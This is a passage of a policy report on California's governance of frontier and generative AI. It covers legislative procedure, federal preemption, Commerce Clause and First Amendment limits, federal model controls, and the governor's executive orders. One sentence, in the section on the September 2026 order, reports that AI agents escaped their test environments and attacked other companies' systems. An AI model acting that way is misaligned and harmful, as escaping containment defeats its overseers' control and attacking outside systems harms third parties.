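# How California Governs Frontier and Generative AI: Its Policy Options and Their Economic and Security Trade-offs

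## Background: California's AI industry, its lawmakers and the terms they use

Most of the leading companies in artificial intelligence (AI) have their headquarters in California, and since 2023 the governor and legislature have adopted a growing number of rules for what those companies build and sell. Some rules cover everyday products such as chatbots, while others cover a handful of very large models that lawmakers fear could kill people or cause large-scale damage if they are misused or malfunction. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a September 2026 survey of bills the legislature had just passed, lists measures that apply to employers, advertisers, online platforms, healthcare providers, AI developers and attorneys.

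### The technology and its vocabulary

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code. Each generative AI product uses a model, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. An automated process called training sets these numbers. Computers feed the model examples, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this until the predictions are good.

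Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26.

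SB 53, a 2025 California statute on the safety of frontier models, defines them as general-purpose models whose developers used more than 10^26 operations to train them. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, described California as the first state to regulate the developers of these models directly. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 of them working together would need about four months.

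Frontier models and generative AI overlap but are not the same. The best-known frontier models are generative AI because they produce text and code. A small image generator that runs on a laptop is also generative AI, but it falls far below the threshold for a frontier model. A law on frontier models may therefore bind only a few companies rather than the thousands that a law on generative AI can reach.

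An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A company can instead keep the parameters on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model. The difference matters legally because a developer can comply with an order to shut down a model it keeps private, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

### Why one state's choices matter

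By the state's own count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. Governor Gavin Newsom cited that figure in *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), which he signed on 18 September 2026. His office had announced the same figure on 12 March 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025) and repeated it that June in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). It put the count at 33 in a December 2025 release about the Californians on a magazine's list of AI leaders (California Governor's Office, 2025).

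The count deserves some caution because it comes from an office that wants to show the state's rules and its prosperity going together, and the September 2026 order identifies neither the ranking behind it nor the measure of size. But if "private" in the order means privately held, the count leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, all headquartered in the state. Whatever the exact number, a very large part of the industry is within the California legislature's jurisdiction.

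California's influence also comes from the size of its market. It would be the world's fourth-largest economy if it were a country, the California Governor's Office (2025) said when Newsom signed SB 53. Companies that want to sell there may find it simpler to meet California's standard everywhere than to run two versions of a product, and other legislatures may copy the standard. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, traces this influence, known as the "California Effect", through fields from the environment to consumer protection.

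Privacy law is the nearest precedent. Kohler counts at least nineteen states that have adopted comprehensive consumer privacy laws since 2018, the year California enacted its own. The timing suggests that California influenced other states, but it's unclear how much, because many of the state laws also echo the European Union's privacy regulation, which took effect the same year. If California's standard becomes the national one in practice, people in the other 49 states live under rules that nobody they elected voted for. That complaint is part of the case for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

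Congress has so far left states largely free to regulate AI. A bipartisan discussion draft of a federal bill would override, for three years, state and local rules on developing AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but no member had formally introduced it as of early December 2026.

### How a California bill becomes law

The legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. Its two-year sessions begin in December of each even-numbered year. The California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) lists one session ending on 30 November 2026 and the next, for 2027–28, starting on 7 December. A bill's prefix shows the house where it started, SB for the Senate and AB for the Assembly. Numbering restarts each session, so the newest bills have numbers as low as AB 1.

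Anyone can have the idea for a bill, but a legislator must introduce it, and that legislator is called the bill's author. In California, a "sponsor" is an outside group or official who proposes or backs the bill, so the attorney general or an advocacy organization can sponsor a bill without having a vote. Each legislator may introduce up to 35 bills per session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. That limit allows 4,200 bills in total, but only a fraction reach a floor vote.

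Committees largely decide which bills advance. A policy committee hears witnesses for and against a bill and may amend it, and a fiscal committee reviews what it would cost the state. A bill that survives goes to the floor, where most bills need 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. The second house then repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first house must agree to the changes. For example, a California Legislature (2025) analysis records that the Assembly amended SB 53, a Senate bill, on 5 September 2025, about three weeks before it became law.

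The last weeks of the session are crowded in an election year. Under the 2026 calendar, policy committees had until 2 July to act on bills and fiscal committees had until 14 August, with the rest of August reserved for floor sessions. Both houses had to finish by 31 August. The *California Constitution* bars them from passing ordinary bills after that date in even-numbered years, with exceptions that include elections, taxes and urgent measures. In odd-numbered years, according to the California Budget Center's *State Budget Process and Legislative Process Key Activities and Deadlines*, the leaders of the two houses choose the closing date, typically in September. A bill from the first year of the two-year session can carry over into the second if it has passed its original house by 31 January.

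The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without a signature. The California Department of General Services' *Bills (AB/SB)* notes that the state has no "pocket veto", which sometimes lets a US president kill a bill by ignoring it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The governor usually has 12 days to act. For bills that arrive at the end of an election-year session, the constitution extends the deadline to 30 September; in odd years, the governor gets 30 days from the start of the recess. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026) put the number of bills before Newsom in 2026 at 1,160.

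A statute passed in a regular session takes effect on 1 January of the following year unless it names a later date, according to the California Secretary of State's *Bill Chapters*. This delay matters for AI. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors two of the December 2026 bills, told followers that AI systems might begin fully designing their own successors in 2027. An ordinary bill that the governor signs in 2027 will not take effect until January 2028.

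There are two faster routes. An urgency statute can take effect as soon as the governor signs it and the secretary of state files it, but it needs a much broader coalition because two-thirds of each house must approve it (27 senators and 54 Assembly members). The governor can also call a special session, whose ordinary statutes take effect 90 days after it adjourns, but this leaves legislators less time to find mistakes.

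### Who does what

Six public bodies appear again and again in California's AI policy.

- The legislature writes the statutes and can amend or repeal them.
- The governor signs or vetoes bills and directs state agencies through executive orders, which are written instructions to those agencies.
- The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) oversees the state's own technology and is setting up the system by which outside organizations will apply to check AI models for safety risks.
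- The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), best known for its work on fires and earthquakes, receives the reports of serious safety incidents that SB 53 requires from developers.
- The attorney general, an elected official independent of the governor, sues companies that break state law and, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes, enforces that statute's civil penalties.
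- The California Privacy Protection Agency writes and enforces rules under the state's consumer privacy law, including rules on automated decisions about people.

California has so far added AI duties to existing offices, whose staff it hired for other work, so none of the six is a dedicated AI regulator.

### A change of governor

Newsom has signed or vetoed every bill in this history. He leaves office in January 2027 because state law bars him from a third term. On 3 November 2026 voters elected Xavier Becerra, a fellow Democrat, to succeed him over the Republican Steve Hilton (Austin, 2026, *Democrat Xavier Becerra wins California governor’s race, defeating Republican Steve Hilton*, Associated Press). Becerra has been a congressman, health secretary under President Joe Biden and the state's attorney general, a job in which he enforced California law.

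It is less certain how Becerra will use the office. Kuang (2026), in *It's official*, expected no great departure from Newsom's policies and described Becerra as a risk-averse politician who avoids sweeping promises, but her examples were housing, energy and the state's disputes with President Donald Trump. He has been blunter about AI. Responding to recommendations that Newsom released in November, Becerra said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That article draws on the governor's press releases, which quoted only supporters of the plan. Becerra's pledge also does not commit him to signing a particular bill.

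Becerra will probably have to decide soon. White (2026) reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the bills lawmakers introduced in December will get hearings in 2027. Any that pass will go to him.

### Timeline

- **6 September 2023:** Newsom issues Executive Order N-12-23, which tells state agencies how to use generative AI and to identify its risks.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a bill that, in Kohler's summary, would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the most sophisticated models.
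- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- **September 2026:** Newsom signs SB 813, on independent organizations that check AI for safety risks, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.
- **18 November 2026:** Newsom releases recommendations for independent testing, an emergency shutdown power and limits on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors with little or no human input.
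- **7 December 2026:** The 2027–28 session opens, and lawmakers introduce AB 1, SB 27 and other AI bills, a package that, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

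## Checking what a state may lawfully regulate

Any AI bill that Becerra signs in 2027 may end up in court. A company that wants to block the law has three main arguments: that federal law displaces it, that it burdens trade between states too heavily, and that it forces the company to speak in violation of the First Amendment. The state has to defeat all three to keep the law.

### When federal law displaces state law

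Preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and lawyers divide it into three kinds.

Express preemption is the simplest kind. Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces, and courts decide how broadly that language applies.

Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer, even without an explicit statement in the law, that it left no room for state rules, including those that match the federal ones. Nuclear safety is the classic example. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants. It still upheld California's moratorium on new plants because the state had an economic reason for it. Without a permanent way to dispose of the waste, the plants might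 become too costly to run.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court let California turn away avocados with less than 8% oil, even if they met federal maturity standards. Growers could satisfy both rules by picking the fruit later.

Congress had passed no general AI statute by early December 2026, so a challenger to a state AI law has little federal law to cite. A presidential executive order, like a governor's, instructs agencies. It binds a state only as far as a statute or the Constitution already gives the president that power. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against every federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy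 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Another California case is an exception. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required insurers to disclose their Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had reached with foreign governments. A president who signed an international agreement on AI might therefore have a stronger claim against a California disclosure rule than one who signed a domestic order.

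### The failed moratorium and the December 2025 order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). House Republican leaders tried again that November, planning to use the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a Center for American Progress report that opposes preemption. That attempt also failed.

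President Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, the text of which is the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its case against state laws is that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states push developers to build ideological bias into models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. It gave federal officials these tasks:

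- The attorney general was to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and to make states on the list ineligible for part of a federal broadband program called BEAD.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that pass conflicting AI laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them while the grant runs.
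- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones, but only after Commerce published its list.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption statute for Congress, which suggests that the order alone could not preempt state laws. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, most data center infrastructure, and the state's own purchase and use of AI. An earlier version of the order criticized SB 53 by name, but the White House cut that paragraph before Trump signed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*.

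The order has produced little law. The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026 in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. Its first target seems to have been Colorado, whose AI Act prohibited "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. No court ruled on the challenge, because in May Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one based on notices to consumers.

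The FTC's statement was due in March, but on 1 July the commission voted only to seek comment on a proposed version, under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. That slightly overstates the point, because a federal agency can preempt state law through binding rules if Congress has authorized it to make them. But a policy statement is not binding, and a court could disregard it.

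The funding threat has had more effect. *New BEAD*, a post on the telecoms consultant's blog POTs and PANs, estimates that BEAD has over $20 billion in "non-deployment" money, which is left over after states pay to build networks. Louisiana legislators stopped work on AI bills after the White House threatened BEAD funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. The same article says that in 2025 a California legislator withdrew a bill on cheap internet plans because she feared for the state's $1.86 billion in BEAD funds.

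California could contest such a condition. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition on federal money must be clear and related to the program's purpose, and the spending power belongs to Congress. An AI safety law probably has little to do with rural broadband. But a lawsuit takes years, and a state that needs the money now may prefer to comply.

The administration's remaining tactic is to pressure Republican allies directly. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that it has done this in Florida and Utah. The tactic is of little use in California, where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office.

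### What Congress might do

A federal statute preempting state AI laws would change what states may lawfully regulate. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to broadly preempt these laws and have existing agencies regulate AI lightly, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that any such statute would need votes from both parties.

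The most serious bipartisan attempt at preemption is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. The draft defines development broadly, to include everything a developer does or directs before deployment (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

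The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names two California laws as targets of that wording: AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated media. The draft would have turned the duties in SB 53 and similar New York and Illinois laws into national ones. It would very likely have preempted a California limit on self-improving AI as well, since such a limit would govern how developers build models. States would have kept their rules on deployment and use, along with product liability, civil rights, consumer privacy and other general law.

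The sponsors' best argument is that the draft would also have imposed oversight. It would have required large developers to undergo outside audits and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard themselves, even if the federal government did not act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) recorded critics' objection that Congress would be replacing a state floor with a federal ceiling.

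Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft's frontier-model provisions into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Nobody introduced the whole draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day. The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 as one of the clause's intended targets and mentions no three-year limit.

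AB 2013 would probably survive this version, because a summary of training data has little to do with catastrophic risk. A state emergency shutdown power also falls outside the three areas. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models, and federal officials could suspend them only through this power, but the bill's summary does not apply that limit to states. A developer could still bring a conflict preemption claim, arguing that a California shutdown order obstructs the federal scheme.

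State duties might also lapse before the federal ones exist, because the new federal office would have 180 days to write its main rules. In comments collected by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office in *What They're Saying*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress to close this gap.

A new summary of the bill, which Trahan published on 19 November, is more favorable to California. It calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. SB 53 could then survive wherever it is stricter than the federal law, though someone would have to decide what counts as stricter.

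H.R. 9925 will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Trump will still be able to veto bills, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described his White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. California can't count on a federal floor, but broad preemption looks less likely than it did a year ago.

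### Rules that reach beyond the state's borders

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this power a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has not acted. A state may not favor its own businesses over those from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a law that treats both alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

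The Supreme Court's main recent decision on state laws that affect business in other states is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Court upheld the ban by five votes to four. It rejected the producers' theory that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

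The justices split on *Pike*. Some in the majority thought judges have no way to weigh animal welfare against dollars. Others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate trade, since a farm could convert entirely, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. The four dissenters would have let the *Pike* claim proceed. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test, so AI companies can still use it to challenge state laws.

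Suppose California requires every developer that offers a frontier model to Californians to publish a safety plan, and a Texas company trains such a model in Tennessee. The rule does not discriminate, because it treats Texan and Californian companies alike. It affects what people do in Texas and Tennessee, but so did the pork rule. It should also survive the remaining test, *Pike*. The burden is the cost of writing and following a plan, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. The benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that harms Californians, which is hard to measure but plainly a legitimate aim.

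A limit on how developers train models would be harder to defend. A company can't easily train a separate model for California the way it can write a separate document, so it would have to change its product nationwide or leave the state. *Ross* still helps the state, because the pork law also concerned production methods in other states, but that law applied to sales in California. California would almost certainly lose if it tried to forbid a Texas company that does no business in the state from training a model in Tennessee. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, drew a similar line in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), when it struck down the part of a California law that imposed royalties on art sales in other states.

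The fullest argument that states have overreached comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and so has a stake in the answer. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, accept that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. They argue that rules on model development are different because a developer cannot keep its model out of one state. A company with no New York customers could still be liable there if someone else builds a New York service on its model. Developers of open-weight models are the most exposed, since they cannot control who downloads them. A small firm is also less able than a large one to absorb the cost or pass it on. Perault and Ramaswamy note that some courts still enforce a geographic limit after *Ross*. In 2025 the federal appeals court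 for Minnesota struck down that state's law on drug prices because it controlled sales elsewhere.

Defenders of state power respond mostly by citing *Ross*, in which the Court held that high compliance costs and changes to national business practice are not enough to invalidate a law. They argue that a developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse customers in California, much as a farmer can stop shipping pork there. Many of the companies that a California law covers also have their headquarters in the state, so much of the conduct is local. If the combined effect on the country is too great, they add, Congress has the constitutional power to fix it.

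For laws on the largest models, the defenders have the stronger argument. The strongest parts of the a16z argument concern start-ups, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The open-weight problem is more serious, because the pork law survived partly because producers could choose to withdraw from California, and a company that has published its weights cannot.

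No court had tested the Commerce Clause argument on an AI law when Colorado repealed its AI Act, the obvious test case. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists a Commerce Clause claim in xAI's complaint. The Justice Department's own complaint relied on equal protection, even though interstate commerce is the first ground Trump's order suggests for such suits.

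### When a state may force a company to disclose

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and few pass. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible.

Commercial speech gets less protection. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, as on food labels, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. California has misjudged these limits before. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the state probably could not require pregnancy centers opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded abortions.

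Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 matter most for AI. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made large social media companies report to the state on how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that the reports went well beyond the terms of a commercial transaction because they forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court objected to a children's privacy law that required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because the state was making companies give opinions about speech and then act as its censors.

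xAI relied on the same principles when it sued over AB 2013 in December 2025. It also claimed that the summaries would reveal trade secrets, which would amount to taking its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). His reasoning on speech, which Reason (2026) quotes, was that the law probably compels only commercial speech: the summaries give people information with which to choose between one company's model and another's.

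xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal was still pending in late July, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected an opinion before the end of 2026. The company's opponents are worried. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported fears among legal experts that a broad ruling for the company could undo disclosure laws far beyond training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free speech organization that might have been expected to dislike compelled speech, supports transparency laws on the ground that users need the information to make decisions.

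SB 53 falls between these precedents. When a developer publishes its testing procedures, it describes its own conduct, which is close to what Judge Bernal accepted. Requiring it to publish its view of how dangerous its model is comes closer to compelling the kind of opinions that troubled the court in *NetChoice*. The state would reply that the chance of a model helping somebody make a biological weapon is a technical question about a product, not a political one about speech. That seems right as long as the law is limited to physical harm and cyberattacks. The argument would be much weaker for a rule that made developers report on "misinformation". A federal disclosure law that preempted California's would face the same First Amendment test.

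### Federal controls on models in 2026

The federal government has also begun to control some model releases directly. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. The order calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

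Events soon cast doubt on whether the framework was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls (rules on sending sensitive technology abroad) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article concludes that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. Outsiders can't easily check how it works, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

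None of this displaces state safety law. A developer can show a model to federal officials and still publish the safety plan that California requires. If both governments order it to suspend a model, it can obey both. State and federal rules could conflict if California required a company to keep offering a model that the federal government has restricted, or to publish technical details that export controls keep from foreigners, who can read any public website. California could not enforce either requirement.

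The federal actions leave states a fairly clear role. The federal government has classified intelligence about foreign threats and control over exports, and states have neither. But federal officials are examining models in private, under terms they can change at will. Public disclosure, incident reports to a state agency and lawsuits by injured people don't depend on the president's goodwill.

### A drafting checklist

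- Record the expected harm to Californians in the bill's findings, with evidence, because a court that applies *Pike* will need local benefits to weigh.
- Attach duties to models that a company offers or uses in California, wherever it trained them, and leave alone conduct with no connection to the state.
- Treat companies from every state alike, and leave them a practical way to comply. For open-weight models, limit the duties to what the developer controls before it publishes the weights.
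- Where a rule on deployment would do the same job as a rule on development, choose deployment. The Great American AI Act draft would have spared it.
- Ask for facts about a company's own products and procedures, not for its opinions on disputed political topics.
- Let companies redact trade secrets, security details and anything that federal law forbids them to publish.
- Defer to equivalent federal rules. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, so that a developer can meet the state duty by complying with the federal one.
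- Put each duty in its own section and add a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. After *X Corp.*, California gave up the reports on disputed content but kept the duty to post terms of service.

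## Choosing between a statute, an executive order, an agency rule and a ballot measure

California can regulate AI through a statute, an executive order, an agency rule or a ballot measure. An executive order takes effect the day the governor signs it, but it normally can't bind companies. A ballot measure can bind every AI company in the state, but it can then stay in force for years even if it contains mistakes.

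| | Whom it can bind | How fast it acts | How long it lasts | What it takes to change | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | Companies, individuals and state bodies | Months to pass, then usually the next 1 January | Until repeal | A majority of both houses and the governor's signature | Affected parties in court; voters by referendum |
| **Executive order** | Agencies under the governor | At once | Until a governor rescinds it | One signature | Courts can review it, but few people have grounds to sue |
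| **Agency rule** | Anyone the underlying statute covers | One to several years | Until the agency or legislature changes it | A new round of rulemaking, or a statute | Affected parties in court |
| **Ballot measure** | The same as a statute | Up to two years, because it must wait for an election | Until voters change it | Another public vote, unless the measure allows less | Affected parties in court |

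The referendum is a serious threat to any statute that wealthy companies oppose. Opponents have 90 days after a bill becomes law to collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes in the last election for governor. If they succeed, the law is suspended until the public votes. Restaurant companies suspended a 2022 law on fast-food wages this way, and the largest AI companies could easily afford to do the same. Urgency statutes, which require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, are exempt from referendums, so supporters of an AI safety bill have another reason to seek that majority.

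### What an executive order can do

An executive order directs only state agencies, so it can't require a private company to test a model or report an accident. Orders also don't reach the attorney general, the courts or the legislature, because none of them work for the governor. A clause at the end of Newsom's main AI orders prevents them from creating rights that anyone can enforce against the state, so a citizen can't use them to sue an agency that misses a deadline.

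A declared state of emergency is an exception, because California's Emergency Services Act gives a governor's emergency orders the force of law. Newsom used this power to close businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The act names cyberterrorism as a possible cause of an emergency, so a governor might invoke it after a large attack that used AI. The act would be a poor basis for routine regulation, because the powers end with the emergency and the legislature can end the emergency by resolution.

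Newsom's first AI order, N-12-23 of September 2023, concerned the state's own use of generative AI. The full text, on the State of California's *Executive order* page, gave agencies a series of deadlines:

- Within 60 days, they were to report on the most useful applications for the state and the risks, and to list every high-risk use already under way.
- By January 2024, they were to issue guidelines for buying and using generative AI.
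- By March 2024, they were to analyze how the technology could threaten the state's energy infrastructure, brief the governor in secret, and set up "sandboxes" in which departments could test tools safely.
- By July 2024, they were to train state workers, consider pilot projects, and publish guidelines for judging a tool's effect on vulnerable communities.
- By January 2025, they were to update the state's contract terms.

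The agencies did much of this roughly on time. The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page dates the report on benefits and risks to November 2023 and the purchasing guidelines, which were two months late, to March 2024. The guidelines made California one of the first states with formal rules for departments that buy AI tools, according to CalMatters' *If California government wants to use AI*. Companies that sold nothing to the state had no new duties.

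### Purchasing power

The second order, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), tried to influence companies through state purchasing. Newsom signed it on 30 March 2026, giving the state's purchasing and technology departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for vendors. A company that wants state business might have to "attest to and explain" its safeguards against harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and civil rights violations such as unlawful surveillance.

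An attestation gives the state some leverage. A company can usually change a policy it has only posted on its website. Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26*, a commentary by procurement lawyers Rizzo and Buxton, explains that if a company certifies the policy to win a contract and the certification is false, the state can sue for fraud or under the California False Claims Act. The order also asked for reforms that would keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A losing bidder could then help with enforcement by protesting an award on the ground that the winner should have been ineligible. Rizzo and Buxton expect the state's terms to influence companies' AI policies nationally, because a large vendor may prefer one policy for all its customers.

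A state also has more legal freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The dormant Commerce Clause mostly doesn't apply when a state spends its own money, and the preemption statute that Trump asked his advisers to draft would have exempted state purchasing of AI. But courts look at whether the state is simply making a purchase or is using contracts to punish conduct elsewhere. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred purchases from companies with repeated violations of federal labor law. California's proposed ban on vendors with civil-liberties judgments against them looks similar. The state's best answer is that Congress has no scheme for AI comparable to the comprehensive one it had set up for labor relations.

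The practical limits are larger:

- The leverage reaches only companies that want to sell to the state.
- Agencies don't have to reopen existing contracts, as Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) points out.
- "Attest to and explain" is a weak verb phrase for a safety rule. A company with poor safeguards could describe them honestly and comply, unless the final certifications also set a minimum.
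- None of the three listed subjects is catastrophic risk.

The order asked for recommendations and did not itself impose any of this on vendors. In May, the California Department of General Services (2026) told state buyers to expect the recommendations by the end of July. The state then has to write them into its contracting rules, within existing procurement statutes.

N-5-26 also tells the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a "supply chain risk". If the officer finds the designation improper, California's agencies get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. Early in 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic this label, the first time it had applied it to an American company, and a federal judge then blocked the designation. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Governor of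 California, 2026) presented the instruction as a way to separate state purchasing from federal purchasing if necessary. Akin Gump thought it arguably raised a preemption question. That question would probably matter only if a federal rule forbade the purchase itself, since a warning to military contractors doesn't restrict what California buys.

### The September 2026 order

N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, is the most ambitious of the orders because it concerns the safety of frontier models. It came after AI agents from leading developers escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. It gives the Government Operations Agency three jobs:

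1. **By 1 May 2027**, develop and post the application requirements, procedures and criteria for independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that SB 813 lets the state designate.
2. **By 1 December 2027**, finish the first step in setting up the registry of AI auditors under AB 1405, and begin the work that follows from it.
3. **By 16 November 2026**, send the governor recommendations on changing state AI safety law, after consulting Cal OES and national experts.

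The first two speed up work that a statute already required, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). For the third, the order listed four questions on which the agency had to assess both technical feasibility and likely effectiveness:

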